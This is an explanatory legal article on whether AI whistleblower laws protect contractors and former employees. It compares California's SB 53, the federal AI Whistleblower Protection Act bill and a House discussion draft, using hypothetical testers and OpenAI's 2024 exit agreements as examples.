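# Covering contractors and former employees in AI whistleblower protection laws

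## How whistleblower laws decide who is protected

Whistleblower protection laws forbid companies from punishing people who report wrongdoing or danger. This punishment, called retaliation, can include dismissal, blacklisting or the loss of a benefit. Each law protects only certain people (its personal scope) who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger (its material scope). A person within the personal scope is called a covered worker.

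American lawmakers have begun to write whistleblower laws for artificial intelligence companies, partly because the people who build and test a model often learn of its dangers before anyone else. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts the episode. Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises staff at these companies.

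Some of the letter's signatories had already left their jobs. Others who see AI risks early are contractors, work for outside testing groups, or give unpaid advice. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects only certain employees. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AIWPA), a bill introduced in May 2025, would also cover former employees and contractors.

### Five questions in a retaliation claim

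In the standard whistleblower case, an employee notices that his employer is breaking the law, tells the authorities and loses his job for it. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the Institute for Law & AI, starts from that case and lists ways real cases differ: the person may be a contractor, the danger may not involve breaking any law, or the report may go to a manager or a journalist. A retaliation claim can be divided into five questions.

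1. Who made the report? (personal scope)
2. What did they report? (material scope)
3. To whom did they report it?
4. Who retaliated, and was the report the reason?
5. What remedy can the person get?

A claimant has to get through all of them. Suppose Ines, a self-employed virologist, signs an eight-week contract to test an AI company's new model. She finds that, with some effort, she can get the model to give usable help with making a pathogen, and that the company plans to release it anyway. She and Ravi, a salaried member of the testing team, write to a government agency. The next morning the company emails each of them, ending her contract and firing him, and gives the letter as the reason in both emails.

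Suppose the statute in force protects "employees" who report serious dangers. Ravi has a strong claim, but Ines's claim fails because she is not an employee, however serious the danger she reported. The court decides her status first, so it does not need to consider the pathogen, the agency or the email.

### Employees and independent contractors

An employee usually works for a wage, and the company decides how and when the work gets done. An independent contractor agrees to provide a service under a contract and largely decides how to do it. Courts commonly look at how much control the company really had, so the label in the contract does not always determine a worker's status. If two people run the same tests on the same model, one can be an employee and the other a contractor.

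Many employment laws cover only employees because their drafters had in mind someone who depends on one employer for a living and has little bargaining power. On that view, a contractor has other clients and can negotiate her own protections into the contract. The usual remedies also fit employees better. A court can order a company to reinstate Ravi with back pay, but Ines had no job to return to and only a few weeks of fees left to earn.

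This reasoning is weaker for whistleblowing than for overtime pay, because overtime rules exist to protect workers, while whistleblower laws exist largely to benefit the public. The Institute for Law & AI describes whistleblower laws as a limited interference with freedom of contract, justified because punishing one informant discourages the next. Ines's warning is worth as much to the public as Ravi's. The Institute also cautions that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring away someone who knew them. But that is mostly an argument for limiting what people may disclose and to whom, and it applies to employees as much as to contractors.

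### What American law provides by default

Private-sector whistleblowers have no federal protection by default, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Congress has legislated one industry or subject at a time. The Federal Railroad Safety Act protects railroad employees who report safety violations, the Food Safety Modernization Act does the same for employees of food companies, and the Occupational Safety and Health Act forbids employers in general from retaliating over workplace safety complaints. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers a wider range of subjects but protects only government employees. Federal law therefore protects a researcher at an AI company only if the problem they report falls within a subject Congress has covered. Some OpenAI staff tried to bring their complaint under securities law by having their lawyers write to the Securities and Exchange Commission about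 the company's nondisclosure agreements.

State law fills part of the gap. The most important statute for AI is California Labor Code section 1102.5, because most of the leading developers have their headquarters in California. It protects employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law, whether to a government agency or inside the company. Ravi could use it only if releasing the model broke some law. Illinois protects an employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety, with no violation needed. (Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the only state that goes beyond legal violations, but on the Institute's account Illinois belongs there too.)

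Where no statute applies, legal doctrine made by judges may still protect a whistleblower. It varies by state, but it typically at least forbids employers from firing an employee for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy. The Institute objects that whistleblowers can seldom tell beforehand, even with a lawyer, whether a court will find such a policy in their case. A doctrine about firing employees also may not protect a contractor whose contract is ended.

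One federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, does help people at AI companies. Since 2016 it has given people immunity from lawsuits and prosecution for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't stop a company from firing someone or ending a contract, so it would not have protected Ravi's job or Ines's contract.

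### The definitions in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Section 2(6) of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, defines who is protected. The term "covered individual" includes employees and independent contractors, both current and former. The definition does not depend on seniority or job title, and it is not limited to safety staff.

The definition of "employer" in section 2(8) determines whom a covered worker can bring a claim against. An employer is any person or entity in commerce "who pays any compensation to a covered individual" in exchange for work. The definition mentions officers, agents, contractors and subcontractors, so the defendant does not have to be the AI company itself.

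The definition of an employer is harder to apply when a third firm supplies the worker. Suppose Tomas tests models at the AI company's offices but is paid by a staffing agency. He reports a danger, and the AI company tells the agency to take him off the project. The agency is plainly his employer, but whether the AI company is one too depends on how a court reads the definition. On a strict reading, the AI company is his employer only if it pays him, which it does not. On a looser reading, it counts as an employer because it pays other covered individuals, and the bill forbids an employer to discriminate "directly or indirectly" against *a* covered individual, which Tomas is. The looser reading suits the purpose of the bill. However, the clause on internal reports supports the strict reading, because it refers to "the employer of the covered individual", as if each worker had just one. A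 sentence about staff supplied by other firms would remove the doubt.

The word "includes" provides a second argument for broader coverage. Most other definitions in section 2 use "means", including those of "employer" and "AI violation". Courts usually read "means" as introducing a complete definition and "includes" as introducing examples, so a person who is neither an employee nor an independent contractor could argue that she is still a covered individual. This argument would most likely help people whom a company pays under an unusual arrangement, perhaps a research fellow on a stipend or a board member who receives fees. It would probably do little for an unpaid adviser, even if she counted as a covered individual, because the company does not pay her for her work and the bill prohibits discrimination only in the terms of employment, post-employment or contract work. Sayidali and colleagues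 also read the current bills as covering only people a company pays, and they consider the omission of unpaid outside testers a serious gap.

The bill protects a broad range of reports. A covered worker may report an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. The worker may also report an "AI violation", which is either any breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A reasonable belief is enough in each case, so a worker who makes an honest and sensible mistake is still protected.

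The second branch addresses the complaint in the 2024 letter about risks that are not yet illegal. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* includes a letter of support in which campaign groups make the same point about earlier whistleblowers, whose disclosures often concerned conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". Under the second branch, though, the violation is the company's *failure to respond* to a danger, so the danger alone is not enough. Ines is protected because the company knew what the model could do and meant to release it anyway. An engineer who called a regulator about a flaw that her team was already repairing would have a harder time claiming protection.

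The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General, and any member or committee of Congress. It also protects internal reports to the worker's supervisor or to anyone at the employer who the worker reasonably believes can investigate or act. The second option helps contractors, who may have no supervisor in the ordinary sense. Testimony and help given to an official investigation are protected too. The bill does not cover reports to journalists or the general public, so an open letter like the one from 2024 would not by itself be a protected report.

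For those who succeed, the remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, and an anti-waiver clause stops a contract from removing these rights.

### The bill's progress and the defence amendment

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced S. 1792 on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. The Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the same day, and in June 2026 the bill tracker Legisletter's *S. 1792* page still listed that referral as the latest action. The companion bill in the House of Representatives is H.R. 3460.

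That month Grassley and Coons also introduced nearly the same protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as must-pass. Sayidali and colleagues, writing in August, thought this was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They wrote that the amendment also strengthens the proposal "by extending protection to contractors as well as employees".

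This comparison with S. 1792 cannot be right as it stands, because section 2(6) of the Senate bill already covers current and former independent contractors. The mistake would be easy to make because Grassley's announcement, as reproduced by Capitol Releases, uses the phrase "current and former AI employees," which leaves out contractors. The amendment may also cover another group, such as people employed by a contractor's firm. That would benefit someone in Tomas's position, but the amendment's definitions would have to include such people, and a general reference to "contractors" does not establish that they do.

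### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a second federal proposal on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft, a text for comment before a formal bill. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) called it a major step on a difficult path, given the White House's scepticism about strict requirements on companies. Section 113 of the draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), covers whistleblowers.

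It covers the same people as the AIWPA. Section 113(d)(5) repeats that bill's definition of "covered individual" almost word for word, keeping former employees, former independent contractors and the word "includes". The definition of "employer" again depends on payment for work. The official *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan mentions only "employees or independent contractors", without saying that former ones are covered too.

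The two texts also differ in which disclosures they cover. The draft defines an "AI violation" as a violation of federal law or related rules connected with developing, deploying or operating AI. It omits the other text's provision on failing to respond to a danger and its separate category of security vulnerabilities. So although Ines would be among the people the draft covers, her disclosure might not qualify.

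She would have two arguments left. One is that the draft itself would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and comply with it. If the company had promised in its framework not to release a model that could help make a pathogen, releasing the model would break federal law, and her letter would report a violation.

The other argument rests on a cross-reference. Section 113(a)(1) also protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of section 2302(b) of title 5, which are part of the whistleblower rules for federal civil servants. Those rules protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. If the cross-reference extends that standard to private workers, it restores much of the missing protection for reporting dangers, but if it covers only disclosures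 by civil servants, it doesn't help Ines. Trahan's summary supports the narrower reading, since it refers only to reporting "a violation of federal AI law". However, the employers covered by section 113 are businesses and other private persons, so the cross-reference would have almost no effect unless it applied to their workers. Courts are reluctant to read a statutory phrase as having no effect, but a worker deciding whether to write to an agency should not have to rely on that reluctance.

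The draft could also displace state law. Section 121 would bar states, for three years, from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Laws of general application, which should include California's section 1102.5, would survive. SB 53 is more likely to be displaced, although its whistleblower provisions arguably regulate employment rather than model development. Trahan's office, in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), presents the draft as raising leading state whistleblower laws to "nationwide standards". The draft would go further for contractors in California by giving them a protection that SB 53 does not. But if it displaced SB 53, an employee who warns of a catastrophic danger that breaks no federal law could be left with less protection.

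## Former employees: protection after the job ends

Ravi, the tester fired for writing to an agency, worked for the company both when he reported and when it retaliated. Two of his colleagues have harder cases. Lena, an engineer, wrote to the same agency while she worked for the company, and six months later she left for another one. Her old employer then learned of the letter and canceled the equity she had earned. Jonas resigned before he wrote to the agency, and his old manager responded by warning other companies not to hire him.

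If a law protects "employees" without defining the term, it clearly covers only Ravi. Lena was an employee when she reported but not when the company retaliated, so she has to persuade a court that the word includes people who have left. Jonas probably has the weakest claim, because he was not an employee at either time.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Lena's loss resembles what OpenAI threatened departing staff with in 2024. Under an exit letter from OpenAI (2024), a departing employee had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep her vested units, the equity she had already earned. The release became void if she did not sign it within seven days.

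By signing, she promised never to disparage the company to any third party. She had to keep the terms secret from everyone except her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the equity and recover its legal fees. She also gave up all her existing claims against the company, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing, as far as the law allowed.

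The release expressly let signers give information to state and federal agencies, although they waived any money an agency might win on their behalf. It mainly affected public criticism.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign because he wanted to remain free to criticise the company later. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity at stake at nearly $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth. Kokotajlo's own figure, in a New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald, was roughly $1.7 million. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

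The news site Vox reported on the agreements on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity and apologised for provisions he said he had not known about. According to Gizmodo, documents leaked to Vox showed that Altman and other executives had signed papers containing the equity terms, which suggests that he did know about them.

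On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its exit paperwork and released former employees from it unless the promise was mutual, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. So Kokotajlo kept his equity, but he could not have known he would when he refused to sign. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed.

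Kokotajlo then helped organise the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024. Eight of its thirteen signatories had left the company they were warning about, and the other five still worked there. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. The first of the letter's four demands was that companies stop using agreements to prevent criticism about risk, and stop retaliating for such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit". OpenAI had already promised much of this, but Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the promise did not change the law. Another AI company could still write similar terms.

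### How courts read the word "employee"

When a statute protects an "employee" but does not specify whether that includes people who have left, courts look to the rest of the text. The leading case concerns Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids retaliation against employees who complain of discrimination. After Shell fired Charles Robinson, he filed a discrimination charge. He alleged that Shell gave him a bad reference because of the charge.

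The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously in *Robinson v. Shell Oil Co* (1997) that Robinson could sue. Title VII's retaliation provision had no "temporal qualifier" limiting it to current employees, and other parts of the law used "employees" to include former ones, such as when allowing courts to reinstate them. The justices found the word ambiguous by itself and chose the reading that served the law's purpose, since an employer could otherwise deter complaints by threatening to retaliate after the job ended. Robinson had filed his charge after losing his job, so his position was closer to Jonas's than to Lena's.

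Federal appeals courts have since disagreed about the False Claims Act, which protects people who report fraud against the government. After Debbi Potts resigned from a college operator and complained to its accreditor, the company sued her. In *Potts v. Center for Excellence in Higher Education* (2018), the Tenth Circuit held that the Act does not cover retaliation after a job ends. The Act's list of forbidden acts includes discharge, demotion and suspension, which an employer can do only to current staff. The Sixth Circuit ruled the opposite way in *Felten v. William Beaumont Hospital* (2021), where a doctor alleged that a hospital had blacklisted him after dismissing him. Under a law with the same wording, Lena could sue in Michigan but not in Colorado, and neither ruling would bind courts in California.

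In June 2025 the Supreme Court gave companies another argument when it held that a retired firefighter could not use the Americans with Disabilities Act to challenge her retirement benefits. As the Congressional Research Service's *Stanley v. City of Sanford* (2025) explains, the Act generally covers applicants and employees, not retirees who neither hold nor want a job. The Court relied partly on the Act's wording, which protects someone who "can perform" a job that she "holds or desires". The U.S. Supreme Court's *Stanley v. City of Sanford* treats present-tense verbs like these as a sign that a law covers current workers or applicants. *Robinson* still stands, so a law's silence about former employees does not by itself exclude them. But a drafter who describes the protected employee in the present tense may exclude them by accident. SB 53 is open to this reading because it defines a covered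 employee by the person's responsibility for handling certain risks, and someone who has left no longer has that responsibility.

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code forbids a new employer from punishing someone for a report made in an earlier job, which would protect Lena at her new company. It does not settle whether she can sue her old company for what it did after she left. She would have to argue that "employee" includes former employees, and *Robinson* does not bind California courts when they interpret a state statute. Jonas might do better with section 1050, which forbids an employer from using misrepresentation to keep a former employee from getting work, even one who left voluntarily, but it would not help him if what his manager said was true.

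### What "former employee" and "post-employment" settle

The AIWPA removes most of this uncertainty. Its definition of a covered individual includes former employees, and it forbids discrimination in the terms of "employment or post-employment". Its list of forbidden acts resembles the one in the False Claims Act but adds blacklisting, which usually happens to people who have already left. The bill protects "any lawful act" of reporting on the listed subjects through the listed channels and doesn't require that the person still had the job at the time, so it covers Jonas as well as Lena.

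The definition of "employer" uses the present tense: a person who "pays" a covered individual for work. A company that stopped paying Jonas a year ago could cite *Stanley* and argue that it is no longer his employer. A court would probably reject this argument, because it would leave "former employee" and "post-employment" with very little effect, but changing "pays" to "pays or has paid" would avoid the dispute.

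The bill also leaves "post-employment" undefined. References, severance pay and earned equity seem to be covered. A lawsuit like the one against Potts is less clearly covered, because suing someone does not obviously change any terms. Her best argument under the AIWPA would be that the suit was harassment.

### Back pay and equity

The U.S. Senate bill gives a successful claimant reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensatory damages that include legal fees. The Labor Department or the court can add any other appropriate remedy.

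Back pay is what the worker would have earned from the employer without the retaliation. Jonas had already resigned, so his old company owes him none, and the bill's doubling of back pay does not help him. He probably doesn't want reinstatement either. He can claim compensation for jobs he lost because of the manager's warnings, but he has to prove those losses, and the bill does not double them.

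The bill also doesn't cover what employees lose simply by resigning, because it compensates people only for retaliation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic over safety concerns after four months, gave up equity that would have begun to vest two months later.

Ravi can claim back pay, but the amount depends heavily on how a court treats equity. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) cite self-reported data from Anthropic engineers in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a set of proposed amendments from AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. The engineers' median total pay was about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Suppose Ravi earned that amount, half of it in equity, and wins his case a year after his dismissal. Courts usually subtract what a worker earned elsewhere in the meantime, so the table also shows his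 award if he spent the year in a new job paying $250,000 in cash.

| Ravi's year after dismissal | Equity counts as back pay | Only cash counts |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 2 × $557,000 = $1,114,000 | 2 × $278,500 = $557,000 |
| New job at $250,000 | 2 × $307,000 = $614,000 | 2 × $28,500 = $57,000 |

Leaving out equity halves the award if Ravi finds no other work, and cuts it by about 90% if he does, as seems more likely for an AI engineer. These figures exclude interest, legal fees and other damages, and assume the equity keeps its value.

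The bill does not mention equity. Gitau and colleagues think it would probably let workers recover vested equity, and would probably count unvested equity towards back pay or other damages. But they call the case law thin and note that the court in *Shah v. Skillz Inc.* held that stock options are not wages. They would rewrite the remedy so that double back pay expressly includes equity and similar benefits.

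They also argue that a remedy covering only 20–30% of the real economic harm is inadequate. That percentage is hard to reach with a year's pay alone, since doubling Ravi's cash pay already replaces his full $557,000. It is more plausible for someone who, like Lena, also loses equity built up over several years. Her loss isn't back pay in the ordinary sense, because she had already earned the units before the company cancelled them. For her, the more useful change is to state expressly, as Sayidali and colleagues suggest, that taking back equity is a form of retaliation.

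Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and Sayidali and colleagues observe that staff often depend on sales the company arranges. A company could therefore pressure Lena by excluding her from every sale, even if it left her equity untouched. Neither change clearly covers this. The ban on discrimination in post-employment terms might, but adding a sentence about access to sales would be safer.

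A remedy that does not depend on pay may be better for people like Jonas. Gitau and colleagues propose a civil penalty of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, say such penalties should ideally go to the person harmed.

### The 90-day deadline

Under the AIWPA, a worker must first complain to the Labor Department and can sue in federal court only if the Department has not made a final decision within 180 days. The bill allows six years from the retaliation to sue, or three years from when the worker learned the relevant facts, with an outer limit of ten years. Gitau and colleagues read the deadline as the later of the first two dates, which must be right, since the ten-year limit would otherwise never matter. *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents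 whistleblowers, describes the time limit for a claim as "a minimum of three years".

That description omits the first step, a complaint to the Labor Department. The bill sets no deadline for this complaint but adopts the procedure in section 42121(b) of title 49, which Congress wrote for aviation workers. Under the U.S. Code's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, a worker has 90 days from the violation to file. A worker who misses that deadline will normally have no valid complaint to take to court, no matter how much of the six years remains. Congress addressed this problem in the Federal Railroad Safety Act, which uses the same procedure but gives railroad employees 180 days (Federal Register, 2015).

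Former employees are the most likely to miss a 90-day deadline, because they may not hear about the retaliation. If Jonas's manager disparages him by phone in March, he might not find out until the following year. The Labor Department usually counts from the day the employer told the worker its decision, and it can sometimes extend the deadline, so Jonas might still be able to file. The three-year discovery period seems to fit his situation better, but it applies only to court actions.

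The aviation procedure does make retaliation easier to prove. A worker has to show only that the report was a contributing factor in the retaliation. The employer can avoid liability only by showing, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

### Contracts that discourage reports

The AIWPA's anti-waiver clause, section 3(c), applies to company policies and conditions of employment as well as to contracts. It also stops a company from requiring arbitration before someone can bring a claim. If the bill had been law in 2024, someone who signed OpenAI's release could still have sued under the bill and kept any money they won.

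Bullock and Arnold think the clause clearly resolves the problem of nondisclosure agreements. Gitau and colleagues object that the clause helps only after someone has spoken. An employee who does not know that a clause is unenforceable, or who cannot face a lawsuit she would win, may never report. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found this effect in a report that Sayidali and colleagues cite.

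A clear rule helps people who ask a lawyer more than the objection allows, though the objection seems right about people who don't know the law. Kokotajlo, quoted by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, recalled that knowing whether they were legally in the clear mattered a lot to him and his wife. He thought legislation stating that people may speak up would help a lot.

Gitau and colleagues base their proposed fix on Rule 21F-17, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted for its whistleblower programme. The rule prohibits impeding anyone from communicating with the SEC, including through a confidentiality agreement, whether or not the agreement silenced anyone. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. Gitau and colleagues' version for AI would forbid employers from "imposing,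 maintaining, enforcing, or threatening to enforce" an agreement that a worker could reasonably understand to restrict protected reports.

The SEC's rule works partly because the SEC enforces it. The AIWPA relies on complaints from workers who have suffered retaliation, but an employee who signs a contract and stays silent has usually suffered none. The civil penalty that Gitau and colleagues propose could address this, but their draft applies it only to violations of subsection (a), the ban on retaliation. Congress would have to put the new rule in that subsection or extend the penalty to cover it.

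Even with this fix, a company could pay departing staff not to criticise it in public, because the bill does not protect public statements. Kokotajlo risked his equity to keep the freedom to make such criticism. AIWI's publications differ on whether Congress should protect such statements. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure where official channels have failed or would be futile, or where the danger is serious and imminent. Ganz and Koch, in a guide published the same month, decline to recommend this protection because it has no precedent in the United States, although both also worked on the proposed amendments.

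## Contractors: how California removed them and what other states do

For most of 2025, SB 53 covered contractors as well as employees. The California legislature removed contractors in early September, less than four weeks before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill.

### SB 53's definition, draft by draft

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047. According to the San Francisco Public Press, SB 1047 would have protected contractors, advisers and board members as well as employees. Wiener started again in January 2025 with a smaller bill that dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster.

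The 27 March text of the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB53* (2025) defined an "employee" as someone who works for wages or a salary, and also included corporate officers and "contractors or subcontractors and unpaid advisors" involved in assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical harm. The Institute for Law & AI called this scope "close to ideal", because outside testers and auditors are well placed to notice new risks.

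The idea of covering contractors was better than the draft's wording, which had two faults that would have been easy to fix. First, the draft defined a contractor as "a firm, corporation, partnership, or association" and its responsible managing officer, plus any supervisors whom the Labor Commissioner had found responsible for a willful violation. That makes little sense as a list of people to protect from retaliation, and the drafters appear to have copied it from a section of the Labor Code on barring firms from public works. Ines, the self-employed virologist, is not a firm, so a company could have argued that the draft left her out. Second, the draft referred to "covered models", which SB 1047 had defined but SB 53 had not.

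Nobody seems to have objected to the coverage of contractors at this stage. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 8 April, recorded no timely opposition. But the bill did not yet require companies to publish anything about their safety practices, so they had less reason to oppose it.

After the veto, Newsom had also asked a group of academics how California should regulate the most advanced models. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), called the coverage of contractors "a central question" and left it open. The group wrote that broader coverage might make companies more accountable but would also cost them more, because they might need extra reporting channels and legal frameworks for outsiders. The San Francisco Public Press later reported that the panel had recommended protecting contractors and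 third parties, which overstates that passage.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) rejected the cost argument in *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*. It replied that the European Union's whistleblowing directive already covers suppliers, board members and unpaid advisers, and that most of the AI companies concerned already comply with it. AIWI also wrote that companies must open their internal reporting channels to these outsiders, but the directive requires channels only for a company's own workers and lets companies decide whether to admit others. This narrower requirement helps AIWI's case because it shows that a law can protect contractors from retaliation without making companies set up channels for them.

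By July the bill had grown to include published safety protocols and transparency reports. It still covered contractors, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the 8 July text. A separate clause barred large developers from using contracts or policies to stop outside firms that assess catastrophic risk, or their staff, from informing the authorities or the developer.

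The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) floor analysis of the 2 September text still mentions contractors. The Legislature's analysis of the 5 September text lists "Removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among thirteen recent changes. Other changes dropped independent audits and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The final law, in section 1107(b) of the Labor Code as published by FindLaw, defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The March draft covered every employee and used nearly the same test only to decide which contractors and advisers to protect. The final law excludes contractors and advisers and covers only employees who meet the test.

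### The reasons given for removing contractors

The Assembly committee's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), states that the bill's authors narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". The analysis does not specify the concern about contractors, but it does state that auditors and red-teamers (people hired to attack a model to find its flaws) lost their protection as a result.

The same document includes a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups. The three groups complained that SB 53 rewrote whistleblower law for a single industry, and that people could disagree about what counts as a "specific and substantial danger". They were responding to the 5 September text, so they had no reason to mention contractors.

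The fullest explanation comes from Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill. He told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about bad publicity and the loss of proprietary information. Gandhi said that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly. He was describing the companies' worries about whistleblowers in general, so his account does not explain why the bill dropped contractors in particular.

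Wiener told the newspaper he could not recall the details of the late changes, and his spokesperson would not name the people involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener's office.

### Three people under the final law

Suppose Ravi (the salaried tester) and Ines both work in California for a developer large enough to fall under all of SB 53. Dana sells the company's models to hospitals. All three learn that a new model gives expert-level help with making a pathogen, and that the company will release it anyway. Assume for now that the release breaks no law.

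Ravi is a covered employee because his job is to assess this kind of risk. Section 1107.1, also on FindLaw, lets him report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, which includes help with a biological weapon. Ravi may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, his manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate.

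A covered employee does not have to wait until someone is hurt to report a catastrophic risk. The law uses "catastrophic risk" to define what employees can report, and "critical safety incident" to define which jobs make someone a covered employee. The San Francisco Public Press reported that, outside a few extreme cases, the law protects people only after harm has occurred. This seems to confuse the two definitions, since most critical safety incidents do involve actual harm.

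Dana has no protection on these facts. Her job does not involve managing risk, and section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute, protects her only if she reports a violation of law.

Dana's position would change if the company had published a safety framework promising not to release a model like this one. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the release would break state law, and she could report it under section 1102.5. She could also report the company for making a materially false statement about the danger. SB 53 therefore helps ordinary employees indirectly, by making more conduct illegal.

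Ines cannot use either route. The state's Office of Emergency Services accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public, but the pathogen problem would not become an incident until it caused harm. The office can also decline to review a public report, and SB 53 does not stop the company from ending Ines's contract for sending one.

Many employees fall somewhere between Ravi and Dana. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can be a critical safety incident. Anyone who works on information security is therefore a covered employee if the law is read broadly, but a narrow reading covers only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. An engineer might not find out which reading is right until she is in court.

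### When a contractor is legally an employee

Ines might still win by proving that she was legally an employee, not a contractor. The Institute's analysis suggests that people who work full-time for one company on long contracts could count as employees. Under California's rules, even more workers may qualify.

Under section 2775 of the Labor Code, anyone who provides labour or services for pay is presumed to be an employee. The company can rebut this only by proving all three parts of what lawyers call the ABC test:

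- **A:** the worker is free from the company's control, both under the contract and in fact;
- **B:** the work is outside the usual course of the company's business;
- **C:** the worker customarily runs an independent business of the same kind.

The test applies throughout the Labor Code unless another provision says otherwise, and SB 53's whistleblower sections are in the Labor Code.

The company could probably prove part A, since Ines decides how to attack the model, and part C, if she regularly tests models for other clients. Part B is much harder to prove. In *Dynamex* (2018), the case that established the test, the California Supreme Court contrasted a plumber who repairs a shop's leak with a seamstress who sews at home for a clothing company. The plumber's work is outside the shop's usual business, but the seamstress's is part of what the clothing company does. Ines looks more like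 the seamstress, because the company tests every model before selling it and employs Ravi to do the same work. If the company can't prove part B, Ines is an employee even though her contract lasted only eight weeks.

The company's best argument is that an exemption for contracts between businesses applies. The exemption can cover a sole trader, but only if the company proves a long list of conditions, including a written contract, negotiable rates and freedom to serve other clients. If it applies, courts use an older test that weighs many factors, most importantly the company's right to control the work. Ines would probably lose under that test. A red-teamer who had worked full-time under the company's direction for two years would have a better chance, so the length of the contract matters most under this test.

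An employee misclassified as a contractor is still an employee, even though the legislature deliberately removed contractors. The company would also cite that removal, but it takes protection away only from people who really are contractors.

Tomas, who works at the AI company but is paid by a staffing agency, would need a different argument. He is someone's employee, and section 1107(b) refers to "an employee" without specifying whose. Section 1107.1 forbids a developer to retaliate against "a covered employee", so he could argue that he qualifies. The bill's history makes this argument harder, because the July draft had a separate clause for the staff of outside risk-assessment firms, which suggests that the drafters did not think "employee" already included them. Tomas could also argue that the AI company is his joint employer because it controls his work. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's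 *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* treats this possibility as serious enough to advise developers to check that their contractors and service providers comply too.

Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, say that "a good lawyer" could argue that the law covers certain contractors. That seems right, but it gives little assurance to someone deciding whether to report. Ines would have to risk her contract before she could litigate whether the law covers her. A company that regards her as a contractor also has no reason to send her the yearly notice of rights that covered employees receive.

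### Arguments about the narrow definition

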